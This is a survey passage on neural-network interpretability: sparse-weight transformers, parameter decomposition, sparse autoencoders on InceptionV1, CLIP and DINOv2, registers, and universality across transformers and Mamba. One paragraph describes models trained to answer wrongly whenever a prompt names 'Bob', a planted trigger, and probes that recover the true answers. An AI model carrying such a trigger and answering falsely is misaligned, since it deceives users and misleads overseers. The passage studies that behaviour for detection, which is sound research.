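Another option is to train a model whose weights are easy to interpret, much as Elhage and colleagues redesigned neurons in 2022. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

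The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing all activations outside it with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

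One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal as a value to copy its type.

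Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers had also learned something about models that weren't trained to be readable.

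The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because these looked simple, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes. They also acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, a weakness shared by the work on GPT-2 small. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports their approach by reporting that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

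The main obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark, but they call these results preliminary.

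### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for readable parts in the weights of a trained model. An early version needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a version that needed less compute, but they still tested it on small models. In 2026, a team led by the company Goodfire extended the method to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

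Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each part reads along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. Training favours a set of parts where only a few are needed for any one input. The model must also give nearly the same output when the unneeded parts are weakened or removed in any combination. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once, because two parts could have large effects that cancel. Training therefore tries random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

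The final decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Many of the parts in attention layers spanned several heads, so the method can describe behaviour that no single head carries out. The team also used its understanding of the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, a modest counterpart to the handwritten curve detectors.

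Together, all the parts reproduce the model well, with a loss of 2.72 compared with the original's 2.71. With only the parts identified as necessary, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched.

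After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence), and after 160 steps by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" to searches that long, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. It is still unclear how robust a faithful account of a model should be.

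## Language-model methods applied back to vision models

Polysemantic neurons had been a major obstacle for the Circuits group. By 2024, researchers had a method for dealing with them, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), developed mostly on language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied it to the network where the Circuits work had begun.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

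Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's first five layers, the ones that the Circuits group had catalogued. The first layer's dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, the next two had four times as many, and those for mixed3a and mixed3b had eight times as many. Each position in an image has its own activations. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and have small ones.

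The original curve detectors in mixed3b do not cover every orientation. Gorton ran artificial curves with many orientations and radii through the network, as the Circuits group had done. Some SAE features responded much like the known neurons, while others responded to orientations those neurons miss. No single neuron corresponds to these new detectors, so researchers had not found them in months of studying neurons one at a time.

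The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons. One neuron in the second layer, which the Circuits group had been unable to categorize, contributes to features for colour contrast and for brightness gradients at various angles. Another neuron, in mixed3b, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into one feature for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with a larger sparsity penalty, which made the third feature weaker and the other two stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses, as with feature splitting in language models.

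Gorton calls the work a very early report and does not try to show systematically that its examples are typical. From mixed3a onwards, each layer runs filters of several sizes in parallel "branches" and joins their outputs. To save computing power, Gorton trained on only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. A later SAE for all of mixed3b showed that this was wrong and that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with five-by-five filters. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result is probably affected least.

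Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on whole layers from the middle of the network, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE kept the 32 largest activations and had 16 times as many features as its layer had neurons. From mixed4b onwards, the five-by-five branches contributed mainly to features for animals, with poses in the earlier layers and particular species in the later ones. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on a branch with one-by-one filters, which makes sense because detecting a colour requires little information from neighbouring positions.

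Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which features for animals facing left and right both feed a feature for animal faces. This resembles how InceptionV1 joins its two pathways for dogs' heads. However, the study gives only examples, and many of the animal features had just 40% to 60% of their weight in the five-by-five branch. It also used the ten positions with the strongest activations in each photograph, which may have favoured animals in the foreground.

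### Images as sequences of patches

Many image models are now transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 × 14 = 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The model uses a table of weights to turn each patch's pixels into the start of a residual stream, and adds a vector for the patch's position. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which starts the same for every image and gathers information for the output. The blocks contain attention heads and MLP layers, as in a language model, but every position can attend to every other, as in BERT.

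The equations for the residual stream and attention heads therefore carry over almost unchanged. The difficulties are at the model's input and output. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so researchers can't make a table of which tokens a head attends to or copies. Patching experiments are also harder to design, because changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" takes one word, whereas an object in a photograph usually covers many patches.

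Vision transformers also differ in their output. Some give a score for each class, but CLIP compares an image with a text, and DINO, which learns from images without labels, produces lists of numbers for other programs to use. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, argue that these differences call for specialized tools. But feature visualization works on pixels again, so researchers can often name a feature from a few pictures.

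### Reading internal states as class labels

The logit lens applies a language model's unembedding table to the stream after earlier layers. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, did the same with E, the table that an image classifier uses to turn its class token into class scores:

p = E · x,

where x is the stream at any position after any block. In most of these models, training applies E only to the class token after the last block, so there was no guarantee that it would give sensible results for patches.

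The researchers scored each result as

r = 1 − k / |C|,

where |C| is the number of classes and k is the number ranked above the correct one. With 1,000 classes, third place gives a score of 0.998. In a 12-block model with patches 32 pixels wide, 60.73% of patches put the correct class first after the last block. Across seven models, the share ranged from 52.09% to 90.35%, although the model with the highest share had only 100 classes to choose from.

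When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in the 12-block model, the share fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the level of chance. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token made no difference. The patches evidently have to exchange information before they represent a class, though blocking all attention between them could also disrupt the model in other ways.

The images came with outlines of the objects, so the researchers could examine the background separately. For background patches, the correct class ranked first in 56.24% of cases. This information could have come from the object's patches, but the correct class still ranked first in 38.68% of cases after the researchers removed those patches from the input. The model had apparently learned to associate classes with their usual surroundings.

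This lens shows less than the original logit lens. A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so the original can reveal an intermediate step such as "spider" on the way to "eight". The class table names only the possible answers, so it can't show "wheel" on the way to "car" unless "wheel" is also a class. Many language models also use the same table to convert tokens at the input and the output, which lets researchers describe in words both what an MLP neuron detects and what it promotes. A vision transformer takes in pixels and outputs classes, so Vilas and colleagues studied only what the layers write and left what they detect to later work.

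They also compared the lens with linear probes. The probes often predicted the class better in the inner layers, but the model's answer did not reliably depend on the patches where they did best. A ranking based on the class table and gradients was better at identifying the patches that mattered, and the researchers could remove up to 60% of the patches, least important first, without lowering accuracy. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only one of the two rankings used gradients, but it supports what language researchers had concluded about probes, that a network may not use the information a probe finds.

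### Naming CLIP's attention heads with text

CLIP has no output vocabulary, but it offers something arguably better. It maps images and texts to points in the same space, so researchers can compare any direction in that space with any description they can write. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, combined this with the method of Elhage and colleagues for splitting a transformer's output into a sum. Apart from the MLP layers and the starting value of the class token, CLIP's representation of an image is

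Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ cᵢₗₕ,

where cᵢₗₕ is what head h in layer l copies from patch i to the class token, converted to the shared space. Adding up over the patches gives the contribution of one head, and adding up over layers and heads gives the contribution of one patch.

Gandelsman and colleagues first looked for the parts of CLIP that matter most. In CLIP's ViT-L model, replacing the direct contributions of all MLP layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same for all attention layers except the last four also had little effect, which left the 64 heads in those four layers to explain. The MLP layers may still be essential, because the test doesn't remove their effect on the inputs to later heads.

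The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 3,498 sentences about images as candidate descriptions of the heads. For each head, their algorithm, TextSpan, finds the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes this direction, much as Elazar and colleagues had removed linguistic properties from BERT, and looks for the next sentence. When the researchers kept only 60 such directions per head and replaced the rest of the representation with averages, accuracy was still 72.77%.

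Some heads had a recognizable subject. The top sentences for one were about places such as Seoul and Rio de Janeiro, and other heads specialized in shapes, colours, textures or the number of objects. Many heads had no single subject. The evidence is not completely independent, because the researchers had added sentences about patterns they had already noticed.

A test on the Waterbirds dataset is more convincing. The dataset combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads for locations and replaced their direct contributions with the average values. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five attempts with ten random heads. In a larger model, ViT-H, it rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. The descriptions were therefore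 good enough to guide a useful change, but the improvement depended heavily on the model.

The contributions of individual image patches also gave a heat map for any text description. Gandelsman and colleagues used these maps to separate objects from their background and labelled 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 69.21% for the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues and 60.63% for attention rollout. The maps worked well in large part because CLIP's late heads write almost directly to the output, which leaves little further processing that the maps don't cover.

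Extending the method to other models takes extra work. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the simple sum doesn't apply directly to vision transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids of patches. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies versions of CLIP built on a convolutional network, with attention only at the end. These have few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head represents several. The paper splits the output further, into contributions from neuron-head pairs.

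### Background patches that store global information

Researchers liked the original DINO partly because its attention maps clearly outlined objects. The maps of its successor, DINOv2, had bright spots in empty parts of the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to a small number of patches whose final activations were about ten times as long as the others. In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, most patches had activations with a length below 100, but 2.37% had activations longer than 150. These outliers emerged about a third of the way through training, from around layer 15 onward, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

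The outliers were mostly in uniform areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to test what the outliers contained. A probe could identify the exact position of 41.7% of normal patches but only 22.8% of outliers, and it was also worse at reconstructing the outliers' pixels. However, the outliers contained much more information about the image as a whole. A classifier given a single patch from a photograph of an aircraft identified the aircraft's model correctly 17.1% of the time when the patch was normal and 79.1% of the time when it was an outlier.

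Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model recognizes patches it doesn't need and reuses their positions to store global information. To store that information elsewhere, they added "registers", extra input tokens with learned starting values that the model discards at the end. With four registers, the outliers disappeared from DINOv2 and from two other kinds of vision transformer. An existing method for finding objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset with DINOv2, but became slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, so the main benefit was for tasks that depend on individual patches.

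Language researchers had already encountered both the problem and the remedy. "Attention sinks" in language models attract a great deal of attention, as the separator token does in BERT, and they have unusually large activations. Adding extra tokens as memory had already improved machine translation in 2020. The consequences were easier to see in vision models, because a bright spot over empty sky in an attention map is obviously a poor explanation of why a model recognized a dog.

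*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) offers a remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. It finds the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activations, which is possible because a small, identifiable part of the network causes the problem. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines more architectures, but counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. This cutoff finds outliers in every model, even one with no unusually large norms.

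### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINO

Vision transformers, like language models, have a residual stream, so SAEs are a natural choice for them too. Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 trained SAEs, covering every layer of the base versions of CLIP and DINO. Each has 49,152 features, 64 times the width of the residual stream.

These SAEs were far less sparse than those for language models. An SAE for GPT-2 small typically has 12 to 74 active features per token, whereas the SAEs for CLIP needed more than 500 per patch to reconstruct the activations about as well. When the researchers allowed only 64 or 128, some features were still polysemantic. Part of the difference may be that a patch covers a larger share of the input than a token does. This version of CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, so 500 features per patch make 25,000 per image, or about 25 per token if spread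 over the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at once. The researchers also suggest that images may contain more information at each position, or that training methods designed for language may suit vision poorly.

In some layers, replacing CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions slightly improved the model's performance. The cause is unclear, but the autoencoder may remove noise along with the information it fails to reconstruct.

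*Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that small changes to the training data can give an ordinary SAE a substantially different dictionary. This is a problem if the SAE's features are meant to describe the model. Older forms of dictionary learning are more stable but reconstruct activations less well. The paper proposes requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights. This limits where the directions can lie, so the dictionary changes less between training runs. The restriction isn't specific to images, so it could also be useful for language models.

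Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used this kind of SAE to find 32,000 features in DINOv2. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variance while allowing only eight active features per token. It is hard to say, then, that vision models are less sparse in general, since the result seems to depend heavily on the model and the SAE.

Fel and colleagues then examined which features various tasks use. For recognizing a rabbit, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. The feature disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, so it was not a background detector. A heat map of where it is active would wrongly suggest that the model relies on the grass around the rabbit. They found such "elsewhere" features for many classes. Separating objects from their surroundings relied mostly on features for outlines, and estimating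 depth relied on features for perspective, shadows and changes in texture.

The dictionary also supports the explanation that registers hold global information. Hundreds of features were active only on register tokens, while only one was active exclusively on the class token. The register features that the researchers inspected represented properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion.

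### Directions or regions between landmarks

Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's features departed in several ways from the superposition hypothesis, under which feature directions should be nearly perpendicular and few features should be active at once. Three features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The feature directions overlapped more than random ones, and training had increased the overlap. Some pairs of features had almost exactly opposite directions and opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts.

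The overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every direction in this dictionary had to be an average of real activations, and averages of activations from one network are likely to resemble each other. Fel and colleagues also caution that an SAE will place more directions wherever the activations vary most.

They also looked at the activations without an SAE. The patches of a single image formed a smooth, connected shape with few dimensions, and this remained true after they removed information about position. They propose that each token combines a few mixtures of landmarks, which they call archetypes:

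x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ is landmark j in group i, and the weights zᵢⱼ within each active group are positive or zero and add up to 1. For example, a patch might be 70% "rabbit" and 30% "cat" among the animals, and entirely "brown" among the colours. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the mathematical term for such a sum of shapes.

Attention provides a reason to expect this geometry. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its output always lies between the value vectors it reads, and the outputs of different heads are added together. But the value vectors change with every image, so this argument doesn't show that a network has one fixed set of landmarks. It also leaves out the MLP layers.

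As a test, Fel and colleagues described the patches of each image as mixtures of only ten landmarks. This reconstructed the activations at least as well as the SAE did. However, the landmarks could differ for every image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all of them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same observations.

If they are right, steering should work only up to a point. Moving a patch's activation towards "rabbit" would make it more rabbit-like until it reached the landmark, and pushing further would take it out of the normal range. Researchers also could not recover the groups from one layer's activations alone, and would need information from the attention heads or earlier layers. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, and the hexagon alone doesn't show which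 shapes were added. Goodfire's work on curved features in language models raises a similar doubt about SAEs, so the problem is probably not limited to vision.

### Circuits in multimodal and image-generating models

Circuit tracing has been harder to bring back to vision models than the study of features. Gandelsman and colleagues measured only direct effects on CLIP's output and left the paths between layers for future work. Joseph and colleagues released transcoders for every layer of CLIP and made their software compatible with ACDC, the algorithm for automated circuit discovery. They analyzed how sparse and accurate the dictionaries are but did not trace a circuit.

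Models that combine images with text or actions have outputs more like those of language models, but language-model methods can still give unreliable results on them. Attribution patching, for example, had mixed results on two robot-controlling models. Finding a feature that responds to both text and images, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, also doesn't show which components activate it when the model is given a picture of the bridge.

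Joseph and colleagues examined an SAE that Gytis Daujotas published in 2024 for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image-generation model. Changing the SAE's features can steer the images Kandinsky generates. But the SAE had 122,631 active features for a single class token, far too many for anyone to follow in an attribution graph.

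## Universality across architectures

Many of the methods used to study one network can be applied to another. Whether the findings also apply depends on universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Two networks can have the same features but compute them with different circuits, so a catalogue of features might carry over from one to the other even if a catalogue of circuits does not. A method such as probing can also work on two networks that share neither features nor circuits.

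### Curve detectors in four image classifiers

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four convolutional image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a few low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of on ImageNet.

The universality hypothesis modestly extended what researchers already accepted, that the first layer of almost any vision model learns much the same edge filters. Olah and colleagues wrote that to go beyond such anecdotal evidence, a study would have to show that the same features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. It would then have to find the same pattern of weights between those features in each model.

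### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will always match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and calculated

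excess = average of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures),

where the average is over the other four models. If the best matches average 0.8 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, the excess is 0.55. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in another small model, Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

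These conditions favoured matches, so neurons in different architectures should match even less often. But if models store features in superposition, two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons. The low share of matching neurons is therefore stronger evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis than against universal features.

The few universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that removing universal neurons significantly increases the loss, so the models use them.

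Gurnee and colleagues found more regularity in how neurons affect the output. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, become more common from about halfway through the network. Near the end, neurons that lower such scores largely replace them. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. General findings about layers can evidently hold across transformers even when few individual neurons in one model have a counterpart in another.

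### Small networks that learn group operations

Nobody knows which features a language model should have, so *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses a task from group theory instead. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output the single operation, ab, that has the same effect as both together.

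Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. To calculate 9 + 5, a network can turn each hour into an angle of 30 degrees. The angles 270 and 150 add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, or two o'clock. It can also use 150 degrees per hour and get the same answer. For a clock with n hours, the score for each possible answer c is

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which is highest for the correct answer. The number k sets the angle per hour, so 30 degrees corresponds to k = 1 and 150 degrees to k = 5.

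For other groups, a matrix ρ(a) takes the place of the angle. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each answer by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. A group has several basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any suitable selection of them.

Chughtai and colleagues trained simple MLP networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. They concluded that every network used this algorithm, but the choice of matrices varied from seed to seed. In 50 further runs on the group of 120 reorderings, even the number of sets varied. The transformers consistently learned fewer sets than the MLP networks, despite having more parameters. The researchers call this evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share general principles, and against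 "strong" universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

Even the weak version is disputed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same setup and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. It proposes that they sort the operations into equal blocks called cosets, for example five blocks of 24 according to where one of the five objects ends up. This would also produce scores that correlate with the formula above. Because two teams disagreed about the algorithm even in tiny networks with an exactly defined task, claims about shared algorithms in large language models seem hard to establish.

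Networks may also develop in different ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained with different seeds. Their large-scale structure was very similar, but in two of the models, one part of that structure went through a stage that it skipped in the other two.

### Methods on models without attention

Mamba and RWKV are language models that do without standard attention. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, they keep a summary of fixed size, called the state, and update it at each token. In simplified form, Mamba's update is

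hₜ = F(cₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + G(cₜ),

where h is the state and cₜ combines the current token with the few before it. F determines how much of the old state to keep, and G what to add. Mamba has no separate MLP layers either, but both models do have a residual stream.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods that work on the residual stream. The first was steering, which they tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and on BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They derived the steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and for several behaviours it had almost no effect in either model.

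The researchers could also steer the recurrent models through their state. In RWKV, changing the state once, before the answer began, was enough to make the model tell a story in French. Steering the residual stream and the state together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects were not additive, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

The second method, the tuned lens, predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, as it does in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, both lenses mostly showed the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same table for input and output tokens.

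The third test in "Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" used models trained to give wrong answers whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". The researchers trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions that mentioned "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, logistic regression probes averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. For both models, their scores were close to guessing on two of the eleven tasks.

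Most of the interpretability methods that Paulo and colleagues tested on Mamba and RWKV worked with little or no adaptation, probably because both architectures keep the part of the transformer that the methods rely on. They did not test methods for finding circuits, and they excluded the hybrid model StripedHyena because it contains attention.

### Facts, features and induction in Mamba

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used activation patching to study how Mamba recalls facts. After "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball", and with "Pelé" in place of "Michael Jordan" it predicts "soccer". Across 400 facts, copying the residual stream from the first prompt into the second restored the original answer most effectively at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the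 prompt in the late layers. Patching is also most effective at these two places in GPT models.

Mamba's components were harder to match to a transformer's. When a Pythia transformer of the same size recalls a fact, the outputs of its MLP layers matter at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt, and no part of Mamba has this specialized role. ROME could still edit facts in Mamba at a range of early and middle layers, and it worked especially well on the matrix that writes each block's output to the residual stream. As with transformers, successful edits are weak evidence of where the model stores facts.

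The researchers also tested how often a linear formula could replace each model's own computation of a fact about a subject, such as a person's sport. The formula gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations for Mamba and 11 for Pythia.

In a transformer, researchers can block the attention from one position to another, but this method carried over only in part to Mamba. Mamba mixes earlier tokens into its state through non-linear steps, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could not block a token's influence on one later position without blocking it on all of them.

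The researchers suspect that reading from left to right causes the similarity, because a model that reads this way can't recognize a whole name until it reaches the end. Diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in other orders, would be a good test of this idea.

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues at Fudan University trained SAEs on every layer of the transformer Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. For reference, they repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, which gave 0.76, and with a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing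 the seed did. When they compared neurons instead of SAE features, they found almost no similarity.

The test slightly favours Mamba because its 24 layers offered twice as many candidates for the best match as Pythia's 12. The features that matched almost perfectly were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. Bricken and colleagues had found single-token features even in a network with shuffled weights, so such matches may come largely from the shared text and vocabulary. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that two features can have the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it.

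Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also found no systematic difference, this time between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. By the study's measure, 99.98% of Mamba's features were close to the upper limit of alignment. A measure that puts nearly every feature near the limit may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. Nagaraj calls the support for universality preliminary.

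Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit. In the "Dursley" example, a transformer's previous-token head combines "urs" with "ley" at the position of "ley". Path patching showed that Mamba combines them one position later, using a short convolution, and writes them into the state of layer 17. Mamba can then retrieve "ley" from the state when "urs" next appears. The researchers do not know why Mamba combines the tokens one position later than a transformer does.

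The transformer and Mamba circuits have been described as the same algorithm with different parts, which seems fair, though they were compared only qualitatively. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit would have known what to look for in Mamba, but would still have had to find the components from scratch. None of the models in these comparisons was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLP layers.

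### Do representations converge as models grow?

Researchers can also compare whole representations without identifying any features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. If the hypothesis is right, the features of today's models are a reasonable guide to those of future architectures.

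The test is whether two models place the same inputs close together, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains. One kind of measure counts shared neighbours. If a vision model and a language model agree on four of the ten nearest neighbours of a captioned photograph, the score for that photograph is 0.4. Other measures use the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

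CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

K and L give the similarity between inputs i and j in each model, after removing the mean. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, identifies two reasons larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, the score expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the representations have. Second, researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

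Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs to estimate how much similarity arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures but remained for shared neighbours. As models grew larger, their representations increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between inputs did not become more alike.

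*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the global trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. If they ignore too many, almost any two representations count as equivalent.

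A more basic problem for circuits research is that two networks can score high without sharing a mechanism. Suppose one network represents features A and B, and another represents A and C, where all three features are independent. If A has a variance of 9 in both networks, and B and C each have a variance of 1, CKA is 9² / (9² + 1²), or about 0.99, although each network has a feature that the other lacks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small trained networks and found that a related measure can mislead in this way when some features dominate the representation. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) cites a 2023 result that researchers can push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

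A perfect similarity score between two layers would not show how each network computed its representation. One network might memorize all 144 sums on a 12-hour clock while another adds angles, and both could arrange their answers in the same circle. Understanding the second network's circuit would not explain how the first one works.

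## Which kinds of research survived the change of architecture

Researchers have to decide what to study before they know how widely their findings will apply. They can develop concepts and techniques meant to work on any network, such as activation patching, which works on Mamba as well as on transformers. They can also study one kind of network or its components, as in the catalogue of neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers.

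Many cases fall in between. Splitting an attention head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit is a method that applies to any standard head, in a toy model or a commercial one. But it is useless on a network without attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues could develop it only by studying one architecture closely. Feature visualization works on vision transformers but had to be redesigned for text, so it depends more on the kind of input than on the architecture. A more informative question is therefore what has to stay the same for a result to remain useful.

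### Branches that specialize

Two of the last articles in the Circuits thread, both from April 2021, describe patterns much larger than a single circuit. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studies networks whose layers split into parallel branches. A branch can't use what the other branches compute until the branches rejoin.

The oldest example is AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. Its designers split the first two layers in half to train it on two graphics processors. One half learned black-and-white edge filters, and the other learned colour detectors. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

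InceptionV1 has similar patterns in later layers. In mixed3a, the five-by-five branch has 32 of the 256 neurons, or one in eight, but it contains all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white. If each of these neurons had landed in a branch at random, the probability would be about

(1/8)⁹ ≈ 1 in 134 million.

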